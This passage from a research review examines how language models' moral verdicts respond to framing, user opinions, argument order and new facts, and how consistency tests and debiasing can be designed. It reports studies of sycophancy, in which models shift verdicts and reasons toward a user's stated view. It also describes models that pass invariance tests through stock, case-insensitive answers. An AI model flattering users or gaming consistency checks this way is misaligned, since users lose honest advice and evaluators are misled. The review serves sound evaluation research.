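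Neither detail shows that the models weighed the new considerations sensibly. A test of that would include an added sentence about the weather, which should change nothing. It would also include a reason to *follow* the rule, such as bystanders who would die in the attack on the leader, and a responsive model should then shift toward following it.

### Do models move where people move?

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma, so the researchers compared the share of people who chose to break the rule across versions. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points. The figures for models are grouped by developer or model family and come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations.

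| | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| OpenAI | 10.1 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Anthropic | 7.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek | 9.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Meta | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Mistral | 13.0 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen | 12.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

People changed their judgments most when the dilemma involved someone close to them, whereas most models changed theirs most when the text spelled out the consequences. The pattern is fairly consistent for models but uncertain for people, because the margins of error overlap. For people, the effect of relationships could be anywhere from 5 to 19 points, and the effect of consequences from 4 to 13. Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family over calculation. Most were under 35, and 86% had a European cultural background.

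The researchers then asked whether a model that agrees with people on the original dilemmas also shifts its judgments on the same dilemmas as people do. They counted agreement on a dilemma when the model and the survey both favoured breaking the rule, both favoured following it, or were both near the middle. They compared the shifts using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the dilemmas that moved people most also moved the model most, and 0 if there is no relation. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model, agreed with people on only 7 of the 20 original dilemmas but had correlations of 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion. GPT-4.1 agreed on 10 dilemmas, but its correlation for consequences was −0.12.

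Across the 22 models in Sauter and Schirmer's full results, agreement on the original dilemmas has a correlation of about 0.6 with the average of the three shift correlations. This makes it a moderately good guide to agreement on the shifts. But as Sauter and Schirmer conclude, one does not imply the other, so it is not a guide to rely on for any particular model.

The survey also had too few participants to compare models with people on individual dilemmas. If participants were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 people answered each one. The measured shift in a single dilemma would then vary by about 12 points by chance, which is as large as the average shift. Even a model whose judgments shifted exactly as the wider population's do would have had a low correlation with this survey.

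### New facts in the middle of a conversation

People who ask for advice often reveal the facts over several messages. Tennant and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested how models handle this by simulating 48,000 conversations based on 200 dilemmas. Half the dilemmas came from everyday life, and half were about higher-risk choices that an AI system might face. In one everyday dilemma, a user with a small budget needs supplies for a charity event and notices that the cheap goods in a discount store come from sweatshops.

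Each dilemma had one argument for acting and one against. The simulated user gave them in either order, in one message or two, and favoured acting, opposed it, or stated no view. In some conversations, the user then added a relevant new fact or an irrelevant remark, either in ordinary type or in capitals. Every conversation ended with the user asking "So what do I do?" These combinations give 60 conversations per dilemma for each of four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

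The models replied in free text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each reply from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it), in steps of 0.25. A reply that left the matter open scored 0. On a sample of 50 questions per model, these ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while the humans matched each other 94% of the time.

Irrelevant remarks moved each model's average final verdict by less than 0.03, though an average can hide shifts in opposite directions. Relevant facts moved the average verdict by as much as 0.66 in the everyday dilemmas, roughly the distance from "it depends" to "do most of it". Claude moved less than the other models, by up to 0.4. Capital letters made no difference.

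In the AI-risk dilemmas, Claude moved by only 0.15 on average when the new fact favoured acting, which was usually not enough to change its advice. It still moved more when the fact counted against acting. The results were similar when the new fact was a person with a stake in the decision rather than a practical constraint.

### The user's opinion and the order of the arguments

The Google and OpenAI models also moved towards the user's stated opinion. The average shift was between 0.04 and 0.13, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale, although some individual verdicts moved by as much as 1.5. Claude showed no reliable shift.

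The order of the arguments also mattered, mainly when they came in separate messages. In that case, all four models gave more weight to the second argument. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of a verdict that leaned further towards acting. A value of 1 means no effect, and a value of 1.85 would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

| Model | User favours acting instead of opposing it | Argument for acting comes second, in a separate message | Argument for acting comes second, in the same message |
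|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.77 | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.02 | 1.48 | 1.04 |

Claude resisted the user's opinion but was nearly as susceptible to order effects as the other models, which a test of sycophancy alone would not have shown.

Reversing the order of the arguments switched the advice between acting and not acting in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the arguments over two messages instead of one switched it in 10% to 24%. Tennant and colleagues did not repeat identical conversations to measure how often the advice changes by chance. They set the temperature to 0, but commercial models can still vary a little at that setting. Random variation would not consistently favour the later argument, so the order effect is real, but some of the switches may be due to chance.

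The researchers also argue that models adapt their reasons, not just their verdicts, to suit the user, a pattern they call *moral deliberative sycophancy*. They used a second automated check to find language that helped users feel comfortable with their choice. One flagged reply encouraged an artist to think of a conventional job as a "patron" rather than as giving up. Such language was more common after users had stated a view, especially in the next reply. But the check also flagged replies to users who had expressed no view, so some of the flagged language may be ordinary reassurance.

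### Is a firm model also a rigid one?

Of the four models, Claude's judgments changed least in response to the user's opinion and also least in response to new facts. This might mean that making a model more resistant to pressure also makes it less responsive to reasons, which would be a serious problem for debiasing.

Four models are too few to show that the two traits are linked. Even if the traits were unrelated, the same model would come last on both a quarter of the time. Two of the four also come from the same family, and the models differ in many other ways that could affect either trait.

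The models also faced different new facts, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each one to oppose the tested model's own advice. Facts in favour of acting therefore came up mostly in dilemmas where the model had advised against it, and facts against acting mostly where it had advised in favour. Claude responded weakly to facts in favour of acting and more strongly to facts against it, but these responses came from different dilemmas. Claude may have had better grounds for its advice when it opposed acting. Nobody measured how persuasive the new facts were, so those in favour of acting may also have been weaker objections.

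A model can also respond sensibly to a new fact while its score barely moves. In the conversation about the holiday resort's unethical practices, the user added that armed guards were searching every guest's devices. Claude advised the user to stay safe, memorise the details and report the resort after getting home. This advice took account of the danger but still favoured exposing the resort, so a scale from "don't" to "do" would show little change. Claude also complained that each round had "escalated constraints to justify inaction". It was right to be suspicious, because another model had written the new fact to change Claude's mind.

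Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated all the replies. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the Gemini models look more responsive if Gemini rates its own style of argument as more persuasive.

Sauter and Schirmer's larger sample suggests the opposite. They compared how often each of their 22 models broke the rule in the original dilemmas and in the variations. Models that followed the rule more strictly in the original dilemmas changed their answers about as much as the rest. But the study did not measure resistance to a user's opinion, which is different from sticking to a rule. A direct test would give the same new facts to many models, or compare versions of a single model that differ only in how readily they agree with users.

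### Competing duties

Most of the dilemmas so far add a single consideration to one side, but *RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) varies both sides. The benchmark has 13,914 short stories in which a narrator must choose between the duties of two roles, such as grandparent and police officer. GPT-4.1 wrote three situations for each duty, from routine to critical, and the researchers combined them in all nine ways for each pair of roles. They asked ten models which role the narrator should put first.

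A model that cares about urgency should choose the grandparent when a family member is in crisis and the police work is routine, and the police officer when it is the other way round. The researchers scored each model by how far its choices departed from this pattern:

$$S = 100 \times \left( \mathrm{E}\big[(1 - p_{\text{high}})^2\big] + \mathrm{E}\big[(p_{\text{equal}} - 0.5)^2\big] + \mathrm{E}\big[p_{\text{low}}^2\big] \right)$$

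Here $p_{\text{high}}$, $p_{\text{equal}}$ and $p_{\text{low}}$ are the shares of stories in which the model chooses a role when that role's duty is more urgent than, as urgent as, or less urgent than the other role's, and $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over all pairs of roles. A model that follows urgency perfectly scores 0, one that chooses each role with 50% probability scores 50, and one that follows a fixed ranking of roles scores 125. The ten models scored between 72 and 86, so Shin and colleagues conclude that they are less sensitive to urgency than random choice.

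That conclusion does not follow, because the formula penalises decisive mistakes more than random choices. A hypothetical model could follow urgency for 52% of the pairs of roles, follow a fixed ranking for the rest, and always break ties in the same way. It would score 73, about the same as GPT-4.1, but it would choose the more urgent duty in 76% of the unequal cases, compared with 50% for a model choosing at random.

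The random baseline of 50 may also be too low. Each pair of roles has only three stories for each urgency relation, so with one answer per story, the answers can't split evenly. A model that answered at random would then score about 75 on average.

How often models chose each role is better evidence. They chose a role more often when its duty was more urgent, but the role itself had a larger effect than urgency. Some of this is reasonable. GPT-4.1 gave high priority to air traffic controllers, ambulance drivers and lifeguards, and a controller's routine duties could well come before a friend's urgent problem. Human annotators agreed with the urgency labels in 98% of 300 sampled cases, but they judged only which situation was more urgent, not which should come first. Shin and colleagues caution that choosing the less urgent duty is not necessarily an error.

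A shift in a model's preferences is harder to defend when only the description of the user has changed. Family roles rose from 16% to 27% of GPT-4.1's total preference across the benchmark's five areas of life when the question began "As a man", but only to 19% when it began "As a woman". The stories and their urgency were the same.

### Finding the fact that matters

In all of these experiments, the decisive fact is easy to see. Real accounts are less tidy, so a model may overlook the fact it should respond to. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could pick out the relevant facts themselves in *Discerning What Matters*, first released in 2025. They asked six models and a group of lay people to list the morally relevant features of a story, weigh and explain them, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Hundreds of assessors then compared pairs of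 answers without being told which came from a model.

On 12 stories from earlier research, all six models did at least as well as lay people on every task. The researchers then used 12 unpublished stories that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, and removed wording that revealed which features were relevant. On these stories, three of the six models did worse than lay people at finding the relevant features. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated chance that an assessor would prefer its list to a lay person's fell from 53% to 41%. The models did about as well as people on the later tasks of giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

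Something other than the buried details may have caused the decline. The second set of stories was also new, whereas the first set could have been in the models' training data. The lay answers also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best human answer to each story but took the first one from each model. And the assessors may not be good judges of moral insight, since they rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than lay people's.

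## How can a model become more consistent by ignoring the case, and how would a test show it?

Suppose a developer wants a model to give the same advice about the friend and the angry neighbour however the user words the question. An obvious method is *consistency training*, which trains a model to respond alike to different versions of a prompt, without labelled right answers. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model recommends lying after reading version $x$. Over $N$ irrelevant pairs $(x_i, x_i')$, the developer could minimise the penalty

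$$L(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x_i) - f(x_i')\bigr)^2$$

A model that never recommends lying has $f = 0$ everywhere, so every difference is zero and so is the penalty. The penalty is also zero for a model that always recommends lying, and for one that gives lying a 50% chance in every case. A wise adviser would have a penalty of zero too. The formula contains only differences between versions of the same case, so it doesn't constrain how the answer varies from one case to another.

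With ten unrelated cases and two possible verdicts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer all ten without any penalty. Only two of these give the same verdict in every case, so the penalty doesn't favour stock answers as such. But a stock answer can be easy to reach. In Huang's formula for forced answers, the model chooses an option with probability $\sigma((\theta \pm m)/s)$, where $\theta$ is its stance on the case, $m$ is the influence of the wording, and a small $s$ pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. Good debiasing would lower $m$, but training could instead add the same constant to every stance. If $m = 0.4$, $s = 0.1$ and the stances lie between −1 and 1, adding 2 to each stance raises the probability of choosing that option above 99% in every case under both wordings, which almost eliminates the penalty without reducing $m$.

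A developer can discourage a model from ignoring the case by adding a second term to the training objective that penalises wrong answers or large departures from the original model. Any protection has to come from that term. *Flattening* is the loss of responsiveness to the case that can accompany a gain in invariance to framing, and its most extreme form is giving every case the same answer.

### Stock answers

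A chatbot's stock answer is likely to be longer than "do not lie". It might be a paragraph saying that honesty matters, both people's feelings count and a calm conversation could help, which fits almost any quarrel. In their MORPH-1K benchmark, Kilov and colleagues compare the moral considerations a model lists with and without distractions. They acknowledge that a model producing generic, template-like content would score as perfectly invariant while showing no sensitivity at all, and they recommend occasionally checking the quality of the answers to the same stories.

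Their floor, the similarity between a model's lists for unrelated stories, would expose a model that gives the same list for every story, but it would miss one that gives the same list for every story on a topic, because the unrelated stories came from different social settings and involved different moral values. Such a model could give one list for family disputes and another for disputes at work, never mention who does the caring, and still score far above its floor. A test could detect this by comparing the model's lists for two versions of the same family story that differ in a single relevant fact.

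### Pairs that are not really equivalent

A developer can also cause flattening by training on the wrong pairs. If the set of "equivalent" versions includes one in which the neighbour will shout and one in which he will beat the friend badly, the model can reduce its penalty only by ignoring the beating. Software that rewrites thousands of stories can create similar pairs by accident, as when Gemini deleted a narrator's remorse from a Reddit post.

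Image-recognition researchers met this problem several years earlier. Most had worried about networks that changed their label when someone altered a picture imperceptibly. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) described the opposite failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They called a change to an image "semantic" if it changes the correct label and "nuisance" if it does not, which corresponds to the distinction between relevant and irrelevant pairs. They found that networks were too sensitive to nuisance changes and too insensitive to semantic ones.

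To show this, they built a network that can run backwards, from its internal numbers to an image. Only some of those numbers determine the label. The researchers combined the label numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as it gave the first. A similar attack worked on an ordinary network.

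Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the standard training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the labels in its training data. Once a few features are enough for that, the objective doesn't reward using the others. For the same reason, adding labelled right answers may not prevent flattening in moral verdicts. If every permissible lie in the training data involves a surprise party, a model can get all the labels right by detecting the word "surprise".

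Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to ignore small changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to edits that changed the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using handwritten digits. The defences were designed on the assumption that no change below a certain size could turn one digit into another, but the researchers turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels.

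One of the models they tested came with a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 in the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand within that limit. People gave 88% of the edited digits a new label, and the model agreed with people on only 12%, as one would expect if it had kept the original label every time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed only that the model's labels would stay the same, whether or not they still fit the edited images.

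Another set of edits altered about 26 pixels on average and changed the label people gave. An undefended network matched people's labels for 80% of the edited images, while five networks designed to resist small changes matched them for 27% to 58%.

A better measure of similarity would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. The same argument applies to moral cases. If a procedure could correctly determine whether any two cases about lying deserve the same verdict, comparing every case with one in which lying is known to be right would give the right verdict in all of them. So building a perfect detector of irrelevant differences requires answering the moral questions too.

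Developers can do without a perfect detector, though, if they have pairs they know to be equivalent, such as two copies of a dilemma with the option letters swapped. They should avoid rough substitutes for equivalence, such as how few words have changed, because replacing "a stranger" with "your daughter" changes only two words but can make a moral difference.

Even safe pairs may have side effects. Digit recognisers trained to ignore brightness changes of up to 0.2 became worse than networks without that training at detecting meaningful edits of 0.3 or more, so the insensitivity had spread to larger changes. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. These were small networks sorting digits into ten classes, so we can infer little about language models from the sizes of the effects. But the results show that a model can pass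 a strict consistency test because it no longer responds to changes that matter.

### Removing a feature that does two jobs

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Removing a direction can also make the model's judgments less responsive to the details of the case.

Suppose the activations have one axis for how vivid a description is and another for how severe the harm is. A developer averages the activations over vivid texts and over plain texts, and takes the difference as the direction of vividness. But the vivid texts also happened to describe slightly worse harm, so on average they are 1 unit higher on the first axis and 0.5 higher on the second. The direction, scaled to length 1, is $v = (1, 0.5)/\sqrt{1.25}$. Removing it from a state $h$ means computing

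$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Before the edit, a one-unit increase in the severity of the harm moved the state by (0, 1). It now moves the state by (−0.4, 0.8), so the edit has weakened a sound response to severity by a fifth. A one-unit increase in vividness used to move the state by (1, 0) and now moves it by (0.2, −0.4). Most of the direct effect of vividness is gone, but the edit has introduced another framing effect, because a more vivid description now lowers the severity reading.

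Using vivid and plain texts that describe equally severe harm would fix this example. It would not help if the model represents vivid language and severe harm along the same direction, because removing one would remove the other. Tramèr and colleagues saw a comparable problem in their digit recognisers, where models designed to be less sensitive to some meaningless features became too insensitive to meaningful ones.

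### Scoring both kinds of pair

The table compares four imaginary models on questions about lying. The first always answers "do not lie", and the last tosses a coin.

| Illustrative model | Changes on irrelevant pairs | Changes on relevant pairs, right direction | Changes on relevant pairs, wrong direction | All relevant changes minus irrelevant changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "do not lie" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
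| B: mostly sensible | 10% | 78% | 2% | 0.7 |
| C: mostly perverse | 10% | 2% | 78% | 0.7 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

If a researcher measures only the flip rate on irrelevant pairs, model A ranks first. Subtracting that rate from the flip rate on relevant pairs gives model A and the coin toss the same score, which is fair because neither one's answer depends on the case. Model B scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

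Model C also scores 0.7, although it usually becomes *less* willing to lie when the neighbour's threat grows from shouting to a beating. Counting changes cannot distinguish B from C, so the test must also measure the direction of each change.

A little algebra shows that this holds for any count of flips, however carefully a researcher corrects for noise. Suppose a model recommends lying with probability $p$ in one version and $q$ in the other, and the researcher samples one answer to each. The answers differ with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. The noise floors of the two versions are $2p(1-p)$ and $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of the two floors leaves

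$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \bigl[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\bigr] = (p-q)^2$$

The square is the same whether the probability rises or falls, so it doesn't show the direction of the shift. It also makes small shifts hard to detect. A shift of 50 percentage points adds 25 points to the flip rate, but a shift of 10 points adds only one. Estimating $p$ and $q$ from repeated answers and reporting $p - q$ avoids both problems.

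The single score can also hide a loss. If a remedy takes model B from 10% to 0% on irrelevant pairs and from 80% to 75% on relevant ones, the score rises from 0.7 to 0.75, even though the model now responds to fewer relevant changes. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, so a report should give both rates. The rates also depend on how stark the relevant differences are, so two models, or one model before and after debiasing, can be compared only on the same pairs.

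### Building the test

Software engineers have long tested programs by changing the input and checking how the output changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to language software with a method called CheckList, which has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a certain direction.

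CheckList tested commercial programs that rate whether a text is positive or negative. Changing the place names in tweets about airlines altered 20.8% of the ratings from Google's program. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." made the rating *more* positive in 34.6% of cases. These figures exclude changes in probability of 0.1 or less, which were treated as trivial. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) has since adapted CheckList's edits to large language models.

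A program fails the "You are lame." test only if its rating moves the *wrong* way, so a program that gives every tweet the same rating passes. It also passes the invariance tests and fails only the simple cases with known answers. A directional test adapted for moral verdicts should therefore require the verdict to move by a minimum amount in the right direction, at least where the relevant difference is large.

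*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) offers a stricter check. A *contrast set* is a group of near-copies of one test item, each with a small edit that usually changes the right answer. A model shows *contrast consistency* only if it answers every item in the group correctly. A model that always gives the same answer fails any group that contains both verdicts, and one that guesses by coin toss passes a group of four only one time in sixteen. Across ten datasets, models did markedly worse on the contrast sets than on the original items, by up to 25%.

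Contrast sets require agreement on the right verdict in every version, which limits them to clear moral cases. Directional tests require agreement only on which way a change should shift the verdict. For example, people who disagree about whether to lie to the neighbour can still agree that the threat of a beating makes lying easier to justify.

Because someone has to decide which edits are relevant, Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write them by hand. Software can produce harmless rewordings, but writing an edit that changes the right answer usually requires the skill being tested. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because the test would then target that model's quirks. The work is manageable, since about a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 items for many common datasets.

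For moral cases, several people should label each difference as irrelevant, relevant in a stated direction, or disputed before anyone runs a model. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check the details that GPT-5.4 had added to their stories, and they agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. Agreement will be lower on whether kinship matters, or the difference between doing and allowing harm. Pairs that differ in these ways are worth including, but a change of verdict on them should not count for or against the model.

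The irrelevant pairs should include cases where the model is nearly undecided, because wording can influence the model without changing a verdict it strongly favors. The test should use the same cases before and after debiasing. If debiasing pushes every close case towards the same verdict, the flips will disappear even though the model is no less susceptible to wording. An easy way to detect this is to compare how often the model gives each verdict overall before and after debiasing.

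Testers also have to include kinds of variation that the remedy did not use. A model trained on reworded stories may handle new rewordings well but still react to other kinds of changes. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, kept a sentence fixed and changed only the one before it. In the first sentence, a mechanic called a customer about "his" or "her" car. In the second, the mechanic had completed a repair, and the models had to choose "he" or "she" for the mechanic. The customer's gender gives no information about the mechanic's, but the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the models' choice. A test that only rewords the target sentence would not detect this effect.

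The same precaution applies to relevant pairs, so if a developer trained the model to respond to the number of lives at stake, the test should also vary promises or consent. A written list of such considerations helps. When Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a program, those with a list covered at least 7.5 kinds of ability on average, compared with 3.2 for those without one.

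Finally, some of the answers should be in free text, because a model that chooses consistently between A and B may not be as consistent in the advice that users read. Tennant and colleagues show that this is practical on a large scale. They also found that Claude shifted least in response to the user's opinion but also least in response to new facts, which shows why one test should include both kinds of pair.

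A model that passes all these tests may still fail on cases nobody thought to include. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out, and Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about CheckList.

### Does passing show moral competence?

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Model A performs well whenever honesty happens to be right, but it isn't competent, and many existing tests would not reveal its lack of competence. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

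Part of the proposed remedy is to vary each question in relevant and irrelevant ways. The UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, gives an example based on the paper. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer because of the party but not because of the day, so the proposal is in effect to measure both responsiveness and invariance.

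A model that passes such a test may still be imitating moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. Surprise parties are a standard example of a harmless lie, and a model may simply have learned from its training data that they are an exception. The researchers therefore want questions that are unlikely to appear in training data. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

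Other papers look for evidence beyond verdicts. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) challenges individual steps in a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation should break down under such questioning. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes looking for structural features of competence instead of comparing models with people.

No test can cover every relevant and irrelevant difference between cases, so users have reason to care whether a model understands why some differences matter, even if it passes every test. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. Relevant differences that are unfamiliar to the model are therefore especially informative when testing debiasing, because a model that has memorised a list of exceptions will fail on them sooner than one with a general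 grasp of why the exceptions hold.

### Could a fixed ranking pass the transitivity test?

Wasson and colleagues take up the same distinction with a test that needs no agreed right answers. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse and checked whether the choices were *transitive*. If a model judges violation $x$ worse than $y$ and $y$ worse than $z$, it should also judge $x$ worse than $z$. Otherwise, no ranking of the violations could produce its choices. In one of their examples, a model choosing a military target judges distressing civilians worse than damaging an ally's tanks, damaging the tanks worse than destroying a religious site, and destroying the site worse than distressing the civilians. The model could give a respectable reason for each judgment, but whichever target it chooses, it has judged another less wrong.

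Because models answer with probabilities, Wasson and colleagues used three standards of consistency. The weak standard requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time in every pair. The high-certainty standard raises this to 90%. The mixture standard allows several rankings, as if the model drew one at random before each answer. The table shows the real results, from 60 sets of comparisons, alongside three imaginary models.

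| Model | Weak | High certainty | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five real models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Fixed ranking of values | Passes all | Passes all | Passes all |
| Always condemns the longer text | Passes all | Passes all | Passes all |
| Exactly 50% on every pair | Passes all | Fails all | Passes all |

A fixed ranking of values would therefore pass, and would look better than any of the real models. A rule with no moral content would too, since ranking texts by length (ignoring ties) also gives a consistent order. Reversing the order of presentation would not expose either, because neither depends on it. Wasson and colleagues accept that a process without moral content could produce a perfect ordering, and they present transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of competence.

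Failing a consistency test is more informative than passing one, particularly when presentation causes the failure. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order of the two violations moved physical harm from worst of seven to second least bad. Some other failures may be less serious, since a model with no settled view on a close pair could answer either way and make its ranking inconsistent without making a clear mistake.

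The ideal result also depends on how the model is used. Haas and colleagues think a model that serves many communities should accommodate several sets of moral commitments, and the mixture standard could measure whether it does. An institution with a strict protocol might prefer a model that applies one ranking with high certainty.

A model that applies a fixed ranking of values passes partly because each set contained violations of similar severity, so the model never had to compare a trivial breach of its top value with a grave breach of its lowest. Comparisons across severity levels would reveal the problem, since even a model that generally puts physical harm above disloyalty should judge a light slap less serious than betraying a friend to kidnappers.

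## Can framing effects be removed without retraining the model?

A hospital or company that uses someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, but can ask each question in several forms and combine the answers, or add instructions to the prompt. If the model's weights are public, the organization can also edit the activations while the model runs. The deeper the intervention, the more it can also change how the model responds to the facts of a case.

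### Asking in every order and averaging

Suppose a model recommends lying to the angry neighbour 70% of the time when lying is the first option and 30% of the time when it is the second, an average of 50%. When the neighbour threatens a beating, the figures are 95% and 75%, an average of 85%. The average does not depend on the order a user chose, but it still rises by 35 percentage points when the threat grows.

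This holds for any set of $K$ question forms. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability of recommending lying when the model reads case $x$ in form $k$, and $\bar p(x)$ is the average over the forms, then for a second case $x'$

$$\bar p(x') - \bar p(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[p_k(x') - p_k(x)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the average of the model's responses to the difference between the cases. Averaging loses a response only if the model's judgments shift in opposite directions under different forms. Averaging is the remedy least likely to cause flattening, because it doesn't change the model.

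Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, show how position bias cancels out across answer orders, using ordinary multiple-choice questions and very small models. One question asks what would be most useful at home during a power failure. In all four orders, a compressed version of Qwen3 0.6B chose whichever option was in position A. Each option appeared there once, so counting the choices would give a four-way tie. But when the model's probabilities were averaged over the orders, torches and batteries got 0.38 and the runner-up 0.24. Averaging probabilities, or many samples per order, is therefore better than taking one answer from each order.

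Averaging over four orders takes four times the computation, and each further kind of variation multiplies it again. Sauter and Schirmer, for example, made 60 calls per dilemma. Some order effects can also survive averaging. Khan and colleagues averaged over four rotations of the options, then did the same with the list reversed. For the uncompressed 0.6B model, the top option still differed between the two averages on 19% of questions, down from 42% without averaging. Rotation cancels a preference for a position but not the effect of reading one option just after another. Dilemmas with two options avoid this problem because rotation covers both possible orders.

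Averaging cannot produce a stable view if the model has none. If a model recommends lying 90% of the time when that option comes first and 10% of the time when it comes second, the average is again 50%, but that figure results from the order of the options rather than a judgment that honesty and friendship matter equally. A service could report that the model has no stable view, or pass the case to a person. Breaking the tie at random would treat both options equally but still give each user an arbitrary answer.

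A model's answers can become more consistent and still be wrong. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 open models by asking each question in one order and its reverse, then multiplying each option's two probabilities. This eliminated about a third of the cases in which the answer changed with the order, but part of that reduction came from models choosing the same wrong option in both orders. A correction that takes less computation estimates the model's general preference for each letter and divides it out of the answers. It spread the answers more evenly over the letters but eliminated almost none of the changes. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that grade texts: position bias can be removed mechanically, but this does not guarantee better agreement with human graders.

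### Stating both halves of a probability

Averaging is harder when the frame lies in the user's own words, because someone has to write the other versions. This is easy for probabilities, since software can convert "a 60% chance of success" into "a 40% chance of failure".

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions about medicine, money, careers and legal disputes, with yes, no and uncertain as the possible answers. Changing the frame changed 32.4% of the answers, nearly always to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% went from yes to no or the reverse. They then tested prompts that stated both probabilities in a standard form on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate of change fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, below the noise floor of 7.1%.

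The framing effect would be expected to fall to the noise floor if the rewriting makes the two prompts nearly identical. Rewriting probably removes the frame from the prompt without making the models less susceptible to it. It is still a good remedy because it keeps every fact in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice can be bad advice. Their cases had success rates from 20% to 80%, so it would be useful to check whether the advice still becomes more favourable as the odds improve.

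This only works for frames with a known counterpart. No standard form exists for a quarrel that one party describes.

### Telling the model to be objective or to reason first

An instruction costs almost nothing and could in principle cover any frame. The most discouraging results come from Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, who built a benchmark called *FRAGILE* from about 24,000 moral dilemmas, medical triage decisions, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They reframed the cases in three ways:

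- *Value-tinted narration* retells the scenario to bring out one value, such as security, without naming it.
- A *temporal slice* rewrites the options in terms of "right now" or "months from now".
- *Narrative vividness* turns an option into an action scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

They aimed each frame against the model's original choice. In the temporal version, for instance, they gave the short-term wording to the option the model had rejected and the long-term wording to the option it had chosen. For comparison, they measured flips under paraphrases with no intended frame. The ranges below cover three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B).

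| Frame | Flips with the frame | Flips with a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Temporal slice | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| Narrative vividness | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase. Value-tinted narration had the largest effect, but it did not always preserve the facts. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". These descriptions give different information to someone deciding whether to remove the post.

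When Hwang and colleagues told the models to evaluate each case objectively, the overall flip rate rose from 28.6% to 50.7% for Llama, from 21.9% to 52.3% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 53.1% for Qwen. Asking for a rationale before the decision also raised the rate, to 58.3% for Qwen.

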